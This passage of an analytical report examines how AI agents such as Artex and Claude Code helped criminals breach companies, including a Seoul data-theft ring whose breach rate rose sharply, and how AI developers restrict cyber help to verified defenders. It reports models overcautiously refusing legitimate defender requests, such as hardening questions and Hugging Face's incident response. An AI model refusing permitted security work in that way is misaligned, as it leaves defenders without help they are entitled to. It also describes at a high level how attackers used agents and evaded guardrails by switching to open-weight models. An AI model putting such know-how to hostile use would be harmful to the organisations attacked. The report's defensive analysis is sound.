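Whether AI lowered the barrier depends on what else each person could have used, and the alternatives differ considerably between the cases.

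| Case | Form of AI help | Alternative without AI | What AI probably added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandai Channel | Conversation | The boy's own slower code | Speed |
| Ransomware seller | Code written on request | Reselling or copying existing ransomware | A new product to sell |
| FortiGate firewalls | Plans, scripts and advice | Scanners and password-guessing tools | Faster preparation, perhaps more victims |
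| 14 companies | Agent acting largely alone | Scanners and packaged exploits for some steps | Linking the steps and adapting the exploits |

The firewall attacks are the easiest to imagine without AI. In 2016, a malicious program called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices by trying a short list of factory passwords. The FortiGate campaign reached 600 devices in 39 days, or about 15 a day, which one person with an ordinary script could manage. Amazon argues that the campaign's scale would once have taken a larger and more skilled team. This is more plausible for the work after the login, when AI-written tools sorted the stolen settings and listed further targets, although the attacker also failed most often at that stage.

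How much AI lowers the skill needed for ransomware depends on whether a person wants to use it or sell it. People who only wanted to use it could already buy it from sellers like this one. A would-be seller needed a product, but could have repackaged one of the complete ransomware programs that had leaked online well before 2025. Claude may have turned a potential customer into a supplier, but that would matter little to buyers who already had plenty of suppliers.

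No ready-made tool matches what the agent did for the amateur, and the closest alternative would have been to pay a skilled hacker. A scanner can list exposed services and Metasploit can run a packaged exploit, but the user has to interpret the scan, choose the exploit and work out what went wrong if it fails. The agent did most of this from a short instruction. A patient person might have learned the older tools and breached some of the same companies, especially if their systems were unpatched, but it would have taken more work and knowledge.

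### Careless attackers and chosen cases

Attacks usually become known because somebody made a mistake. The firewall attacker exposed a server, and the amateur left his logs on a machine he didn't control. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another exposed server, from an operation with more than 900 successful exploits. Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, based an August 2026 study on prompt logs that attackers had left behind.

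Beginners probably make more mistakes such as exposing their logs, so they are probably overrepresented among known cases. Suppose 100 beginners and 100 experts carry out attacks with AI agents, and 20% of the beginners and 2% of the experts expose their logs. Researchers would find 20 beginners and two experts. Beginners would make up 91% of the known cases but only half of the attackers.

The real difference may be smaller. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the people in the Talos study had all levels of skill. Carelessness can also make an attacker look less skilled than they are. Help Net Security treats the amateur's résumé as a sign of inexperience, but a person can be bad at hiding their identity and still be good at breaking into networks.

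Publication is a second source of selection, and it favours stories in which AI made a dramatic difference. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones and says that they aren't typical misuse. An AI company can use such a case to show that it catches criminals and that its model is capable. A security company can use one to sell protection, and a news outlet can attract readers by mentioning ChatGPT in a headline about a 15-year-old.

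These intrusions may also be undercounted. Victims often prefer to keep a breach quiet, and an AI company may not want its product linked to one. The company also can't monitor a model that someone runs on their own computer. Victims usually can't tell whether the commands came from a person or a model, so a careful beginner's attack may look like any other.

Failed attempts are the largest group of missing cases. A beginner who spends a weekend with an AI agent and fails to break into anything leaves no victim, and researchers have little reason to write about the attempt. The published cases therefore exaggerate how well a typical beginner does with AI, even if they greatly understate how many beginners have succeeded.

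The ransomware case also shows how a forum study could miss a successful use of AI. Anthropic doesn't report that the seller's advertisements mentioned AI. If they didn't, a researcher who read them would have seen an ordinary ransomware sale.

### What a case can prove

Although the 14-company logs cover only one case, they document it well enough to show that an agent has guided a person with apparently little skill through repeated breaches of real companies. RAND's retest could not show this, because researchers ran the agent against prepared systems. The logs are also evidence against the claim that current guardrails or ordinary company defences reliably prevent such attacks.

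Nobody knows how many attempts are made, so published cases can't be used to estimate how often they succeed. Ten published successes could come from 20 attempts, a success rate of 50%, or from 10,000, a rate of 0.1%. Even for the amateur, dividing 14 companies by 1,000 sessions wouldn't give a success rate, because an attack can take many sessions and a single session can cover many targets.

Investigators can't measure uplift from a single case either. Anthropic's September report defines uplift as the additional harm caused with AI compared with no AI, and judges it by an attack's speed, scale and depth. But Anthropic's investigators never see the same attack without AI. They have to estimate what the person would have managed without it, and that estimate depends on how skilled they think the person was.

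Investigators could make these cases much more informative by reporting failures as carefully as successes. Complete logs like those OALABS recovered could show how many companies an attacker tried to break into, where the agent got stuck and whether the attacker ever solved a problem the agent couldn't. The logs still wouldn't show how the attacker would have done without AI. The closest substitute is a record of the same people's crimes before and after they started using AI. Such a record exists for one data-theft ring in South Korea.

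## A South Korean data-theft ring before and after it used AI

On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul announced they had caught seven people suspected of breaking into about 90 organisations and stealing 8.2 million records. The ring demanded a total of 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of its victims, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

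The alleged ringleader worked for about a year without AI agents, then for six weeks with them, when he breached roughly 15 times as many organisations per day. The case is better evidence that AI multiplies what a semi-skilled person can do than that it makes a novice capable, because he had once tested companies' security for a living.

### From scanners to agents

The fullest account is 박's (2026) ZDNet Korea article, *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미*. The thefts began in September 2025. At first the ringleader, now 32, used vulnerability scanners, programs that check websites for known weaknesses. One victim complained in June 2026 to the police, who arrested five of the ringleader's accomplices between July and September.

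At the end of August he started using an AI coding agent together with Artex, an automated system for penetration testing. He breached 60 organisations in the 44 days from 31 August to 13 October, according to a Taiwanese report, *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026). Police arrested him on 15 October, which is probably why the breaches stopped.

Artex is an open-source tool that a Chinese researcher released in July 2026. The user sets a goal, and AI agents look for weaknesses in the target and try to exploit them. Microsoft found that Artex uses only existing tools and techniques (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft: China’s Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex*). But it tries variations or moves on to the next stage much faster than a person could.

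### Fifteen times as many breaches per day

If the thefts began on 1 September 2025, the ringleader spent 364 days working without agents.

| Period | Main tools | Days | Organisations breached | Breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 to 30 August 2026 | Vulnerability scanners | 364 | About 30 | 0.08 |
| 31 August to 13 October 2026 | Artex and a coding agent | 44 | 60 | 1.36 |

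He went from one breach every 12 days to more than one a day:

ratio = (60 / 44) / (30 / 364) ≈ 16.5

Some reports give the total as "over 90", which could mean as many as 39 earlier breaches, and the thefts may have started later in September. The ratio could therefore be from about 12 to 17.

The first period is a useful baseline because the ringleader already had scanners and everything else that was public, so the comparison shows what agents added to static resources and ready-made tools. He may also have had some help from AI before August, since 박 writes only that the ringleader began to use it "in earnest" then. If so, the ratio understates AI's total effect.

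Police also started investigating the ring before it adopted agents, so its use of AI didn't lead them to it. This matters because attackers who get caught may be unusual. Korean police made arrests in only 22.8% of hacking cases between 2020 and 2025, according to 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026).

### What else could explain the increase

By the end of August, the ringleader had a year's more practice than when he started. His breaches may already have been increasing, but nobody has published the monthly figures that would show this. Suppose they had doubled every quarter, from two to four, eight and 16, for a total of the 30 he made without agents. At that rate of growth, he would have breached about 13 organisations in the next 44 days. He breached 60, nearly five times as many as this generous allowance for practice would explain.

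According to 박, the targeting also became indiscriminate once the ringleader had AI. If he had previously focused on organisations with valuable data and then switched to easy targets, some of the increase comes from choosing weaker victims. AI may have caused this change too, since there is less reason to be selective when an agent does the work.

Some breaches may also have required little extra effort. The victims included 21 golf courses and 12 tutoring schools. If several bought their booking or registration systems from the same supplier, one flaw could have let him into all of those systems. The reports don't mention a shared supplier, but a few such clusters in September would inflate the ratio.

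Counting breaches also gives a golf course the same weight as an insurance agency, regardless of how many records each lost. Three insurance sales companies lost 3.22 million records and three funeral-service companies lost 1.43 million, together 57% of the stolen data. The reports don't give dates for those six breaches, but if they all happened before the end of August, the ringleader stole at most about six times as many records per day with AI as without it.

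It is also unclear how many hours he worked in either period. His accomplices' arrests may have made him hurry or left him with less help. If they had been doing some of the hacking, he achieved the increase with less human labour, and the ratio understates AI's contribution.

All these figures are police allegations that no court has tested. Only 15 organisations had reported a breach by late October. The initial charges cover those 15 and about 900,000 records, which is 11% of the alleged total. For the other 75 or so organisations, police seem to rely largely on the hacking records they analysed. AI agents tend to keep detailed logs, while someone running a scanner by hand may leave little behind. Police may therefore have found nearly all the breaches from the AI period and missed some earlier ones.

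None of these objections seems large enough to explain the whole increase, but several together could reduce it considerably. The case is therefore better evidence for a large effect than for the figure of 15.

### More attempts or more successes

More breaches per day doesn't show that each attempt was more likely to succeed. The reports don't say how many organisations the ringleader tried and failed to enter, so nobody can calculate uplift as defined earlier.

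More attempts could explain the entire increase, even if AI gave him no new ability. As an invented example, suppose he could examine one organisation a day by hand, and one in 12 had a weakness he could use. He would breach about 30 in a year. If AI agents let him examine 16 a day with the same success rate, he would breach about 59 in 44 days, almost exactly the alleged number.

The indiscriminate targeting fits that explanation, as does another group's experience with the same tool. Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with the Chinese government and active since 2021, used Artex against hundreds of organisations from September. Microsoft found that most of this targeting failed, but in several cases the group gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. If attackers can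 try hundreds of targets with little effort, they can still succeed when most attempts fail.

About five in six of the ring's alleged victims had not reported anything, which may be another sign that some were neglected targets, the kind on which agents do best. Artex does not hide its activity by default, and it sends a burst of requests that anyone monitoring the network should notice. Some victims may have kept quiet to avoid bad publicity, but others were probably not monitoring their networks.

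The ring made little money despite breaching more organisations. Of the 38 organisations that received demands, only one paid, and it paid 300,000 won (about $230), less than 0.1% of what the ring had asked for. The reports don't separate demands made before the ringleader adopted AI from those made after, so they don't show whether AI agents helped with extortion.

### "No IT background"

Korean newspapers presented the ringleader as an ordinary person whom AI had turned into a hacker. The headline of 유 (2026), *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, translates as "'Anyone can hack' becomes reality… Non-major steals 8.2 million personal records with AI." He was indeed a non-major, having studied arts and sports. He told investigators that he had taught himself to hack from YouTube videos and blogs.

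But from 2019 to 2022 he worked for a security company, where he carried out mock attacks and, according to the Korea Times, learned to hack. With up to three years of paid experience in penetration testing, he was not a novice by any definition in the studies described earlier, and he would probably have belonged in the technical tier of the RAND trial.

Before August, he allegedly broke into about 30 organisations without agents, which an untrained person would probably have found very difficult. Those breaches are stronger evidence of his skill than his job title, since a junior tester may do little more than run a scanner and copy the results into a report.

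The ring was already making one breach every 12 days before it used AI, so its sixteenfold increase, to more than one a day, doesn't show whether agents can make a complete beginner capable. To learn this, researchers would need a case in which the person couldn't carry out a breach before using agents.

Yu and colleagues' experiment is a closer parallel than the novice trials because its participants also had penetration-testing experience. Those with an AI agent were about four times as likely to find a weakness on the internal network as those without one. All participants had to attack the same target, whereas the ringleader could switch to an easier one whenever he liked, which may partly explain why his increase was so much larger.

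The Seoul police concluded that AI is lowering the barrier to entering cybercrime. They also said that attacks on this scale used to take a hacking group, and that one person can now manage them with AI. Their evidence supports the second statement much better, because the ringleader had entered cybercrime a year before he used agents, and the agents then did work that would have taken a larger team.

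### The attacks on Korean banks

The ring's case is easy to confuse with a series of attacks on Korean financial companies, because both involved Artex and happened in the same weeks. Those attacks affected banks including Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (7 October 2026), the security company CrowdStrike traced attacks on several institutions to an unidentified person or group.

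The attacker ran Artex mainly with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which Yu and colleagues used in their experiment. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The attacker asked about marketplaces for stolen Korean data, which suggests a financial motive.

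CrowdStrike believes, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese, because the prompts were in Chinese and the attacker used a Chinese tool, Artex. The prompts are much better evidence than the tool, since the ringleader in Seoul also used Artex. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that police were still trying on 8 October to establish whether an individual or a group had attacked the banks. Nothing in these accounts connects the bank attacks to the ring.

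The bank case may come closer to showing that AI made an unskilled person capable of an attack. In *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*, Moon (2026) asked CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers what AI had enabled the relatively unskilled attacker to do, and he answered, "All of it." Meyers said the tools had found and exploited flaws in websites, including flaws in how the sites passed requests to their databases. CrowdStrike had recovered records of the AI sessions, which gives his judgement some support.

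The attacker may still not have been a beginner. In one session, the attacker asked Claude to write a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher educated at South China University of Technology. If those details are the attacker's own, the attacker went to a technical university and wanted a job in security, but the details could equally be a false identity. Without a record of what the attacker did before using AI, there is no way to measure the difference AI made.

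Meyers put part of the blame on the banks. The attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a loan enquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for employees, rather than the core banking platforms. These supporting systems had what Meyers called "poor hygiene", and banks that tested only their central systems would have missed the problem. Although CrowdStrike sells security services, this explanation does not play up AI as a weapon. It also matches the FortiGate attacks, where the attacker did well only against weak targets.

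The number of bank incidents is a poor guide to how much AI was responsible. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, affecting about 100,000 people. A later count in 최 (2026), in *[AI, 보이지 않는 침입자] ① "20년 기업 경영하면서 이런 걱정 처음"⋯기업들 초비상* covers 40 incidents that 37 companies reported between 30 September and 3 November, which exposed about 473,000 records. Regulators have not confirmed that AI was involved in all of them. Some companies may have discovered ordinary breaches only because the publicity led them to look.

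### Who else uses Artex

Experienced attackers adopted Artex as readily as the ringleader did. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups, including the Chinese state group Salt Typhoon, that have used it to speed up their existing work. These groups had broken into well-defended networks long before Artex existed, so their use of it is further evidence that it makes already capable attackers more effective. It may also help beginners, whom Microsoft would have less reason to track by name.

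Companies can use Artex to find their own weaknesses, but its developer can no longer control who else uses it. He removed the source code from GitHub in October, after other programmers had already copied it. At least one Chinese company now sells access to a version.

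## Restricting the help to defenders

Unlike Artex's developer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can still decide who gets which kind of help, because they run their strongest models on computers they control. In 2026 all three offered approved security workers help that they withheld from the general public. Defenders are difficult to tell from attackers because both often ask the same questions.

### One question, two purposes

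Someone who gives a model a security update and asks what it fixes may be an administrator checking how urgent it is or an attacker trying to build an exploit. The update, the question and the correct answer are the same in both cases, so the text doesn't show which of them is asking.

As an invented example, suppose 9,900 administrators and 100 attackers ask a model the same question. If the model always answers, it helps all 100 attackers, and if it always refuses, it turns away 99 administrators for every attacker. Refusing half the time would still help about 50 attackers and turn away about 4,950 administrators. A filter that uses only the text of the question can't do better, because the text is the same for both groups.

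Developers avoid some of the problem by answering the general question and restricting further help. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, but offers to help check which systems are affected. A user with verified access receives the demonstration. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version for selected organisations, will also try it against a live machine.

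### What defenders ask for

Security professionals use chatbots for much the same tasks as beginners. In a ten-month trial at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks, 45 analysts asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, studied the records and found that most were about interpreting technical data, editing text and analysing malware code. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on such tools, reports that 31% of the questions involved understanding or writing commands.

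Only 4% of the analysts' requests asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious. The analysts usually wanted evidence and context so they could decide for themselves. Someone hoping to reuse a piece of malware would also want to know how its code works, so a model that refused to explain the code would withhold information analysts need too. The trial covered a single company, and the records don't show whether the analysts stopped more attacks.

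Models have often refused legitimate requests from defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, if vague answers count as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (removing weaknesses before an attacker can use them) and none about reading logs.

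The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned that the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of the others. This may be partly because students mentioned authorisation mainly when a request sounded dangerous, but a follow-up test by Campbell and colleagues suggests that the claim itself also made refusals more likely. Distrusting such claims is reasonable because attackers can make them too, so better evidence of authorisation has to come from outside the conversation.

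### How the access schemes work

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two levels. According to OpenAI's current rules, adults and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on several models for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; users need Daybreak Red for that. Red is for approved businesses, with a few exceptions, and includes models that OpenAI trained for security work. At both levels, users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

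The two access levels differ greatly on the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% with Blue and 1.5% with no special access, so Blue unlocks almost none of this work. The test did not measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because it contained only high-risk requests.

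Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, and to more than 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 more. By 22 May, the partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

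In the same update, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic has continued to offer both public and restricted versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the main benefit for approved users is fewer restrictions.

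Since October, Anthropic has had three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and organisations for their business registration. A firm that wants help developing exploits must also show that it does this work professionally. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof, for example, needs at least two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. Some uses, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are banned at every level.

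Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, which it launched in September 2026 with more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, writes that the program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. They get a security version of Google's Gemini model, along with CodeMender, an agent that finds and repairs flaws. Flynn says defenders can now produce tested patches in minutes instead of weeks, but doesn't say how many flaws have been fixed.

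| Access level | Who can apply | Main uses | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws and patches | Identity and intended use |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack testing, vulnerability research | Identity and intended use, with separate approval for the newest security model |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking flaws | Identity and account security |
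| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attack testing, exploit development | Evidence of professional testing, staff background checks |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack testing of critical infrastructure | In-depth review with the US government |
| Google Fairwind | Governments and organisations | Finding and fixing flaws, malware analysis, authorised attack simulation | Organisation's security history and ethical record |

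### What verification can establish

An identity check shows who someone is, but not what they will do with the answers. The alleged ringleader in Seoul had worked as a penetration tester, so his career alone might not have ruled him out. But he would have had to give his real name to a company that monitors its users' work, which should deter many criminals. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

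Approved accounts are also worth stealing. The amateur who breached 14 companies was using a copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer. This is a good reason for the schemes' strict login rules. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that confirm a login. Google requires its partners to use login methods that resist phishing, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page says partners must also track which employees use the model.

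Developers can also restrict what the model produces, so they don't have to judge the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a customer's own code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model for an exploit. This suits routine scanning but gives up much of what makes interactive help useful. An analyst who finds a strange program during a break-in needs to ask follow-up questions that nobody could have planned for.

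None of the companies' figures measure how much misuse these checks prevent. Completion rates show that the ordinary models refuse more, and counts of flaws show that approved users get useful work done. To estimate the benefit, researchers would also need to know how many would-be attackers gave up after a refusal and how many used another model.

### Small defenders and volunteers

The restrictions can also hinder defenders who are responding to an attack. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's security team first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's guardrails interfered. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

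Hugging Face employs AI specialists who could switch models during an emergency, but a small hospital probably couldn't. It also couldn't easily get approval in time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest level within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is slowing responses for Red Team Access. Small organisations would therefore have to apply before they had a problem. Even approved users may have legitimate requests refused.

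Volunteers who maintain open-source software have a similar difficulty. When Madhavapeddy looked for flaws related to the one in the OCaml library, Claude Fable refused to help, but a downloadable model did the work. Maintainers can now apply to OpenAI and Anthropic as individuals, but Anthropic requires a paid plan, and Google's scheme is for organisations. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company also considers the legal environment where an organisation operates, so legitimate defenders in some countries may find it harder to qualify.

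The companies have made some concessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session after Anthropic adjusted its safeguards. Anthropic is also offering $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and volunteer maintainers.

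But access to a model doesn't give volunteer maintainers more time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. OpenAI's open-source project tries to help by supplying expert reviewers and tested patches as well as reports. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 858 possible flaws in 41 projects, along with 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers had accepted. The number of accepted patches is a better measure of success than the number of flaws found, because each accepted patch is a fix that maintainers were willing to use.

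### Models that anyone can download

Access rules work only while the developer runs the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The developer can't check who uses such a model or take it back.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), the policy writer Uren argued in June that open-weight models had closed the gap with the leading closed ones, so limiting these capabilities to well-meaning users was no longer possible. Tests the following month showed this was premature. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test of 41 browser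 flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20.

To estimate how far a new open-weight model lags behind closed ones, AISI finds an earlier closed model that performs about as well and counts the months between their releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, matched GLM-5.2 with a model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

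AISI warned at the time that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5. It became downloadable about five months after Claude Mythos 5 appeared and seven months after Mythos Preview. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on network attacks, so the lag could be different for turning patches into exploits.

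Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has argued that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already handle, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The argument is strong for those tasks, since a refusal inconveniences defenders and sends attackers to a different model. But it also implies keeping the limits on tasks that only the restricted models can do. When Sacks made the argument in July, those tasks included full code execution in the browser test. There are fewer such tasks as open-weight models improve, so a company that accepted this reasoning would have to review its restrictions every few months.

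### What defenders do with the delay

A lag of several months can still be useful. If defenders find a flaw with a restricted model, fix it and get users to install the fix before a comparable model is public, attackers with the public model have one less way in. Flynn calls this lag an "adaptation window".

Early results from Project Glasswing show how much of that window can be spent fixing flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few were fixed and criticised Anthropic for refusing to release details that would let others check its data. Anthropic had already explained the low number by saying that many reports were recent, that its count probably missed some fixes, and that maintainers were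 overloaded. It withholds details because publishing an unfixed flaw would endanger users. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret for a while, but the secrecy means outsiders have to take the totals largely on trust.

Small changes in the length of the delay can greatly affect how many flaws defenders fix. Suppose they know of 1,000 flaws and fix 15% of the remaining ones each month. They would fix about 480 in four months and about 680 in seven. At 30% a month, they would fix about 760 in only four months. Paying people to review and write patches could therefore do more good than restricting a model for longer.

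Users then have to install those fixes, and some of the easiest targets have problems that no patch can solve. The attacker who got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls relied on exposed login pages and weak passwords. The owners of such devices are unlikely to have joined any access scheme. Anthropic's most useful advice for them, which has little to do with AI, is to require a second proof of identity at login, use safer default settings, and keep logs that would reveal a break-in.
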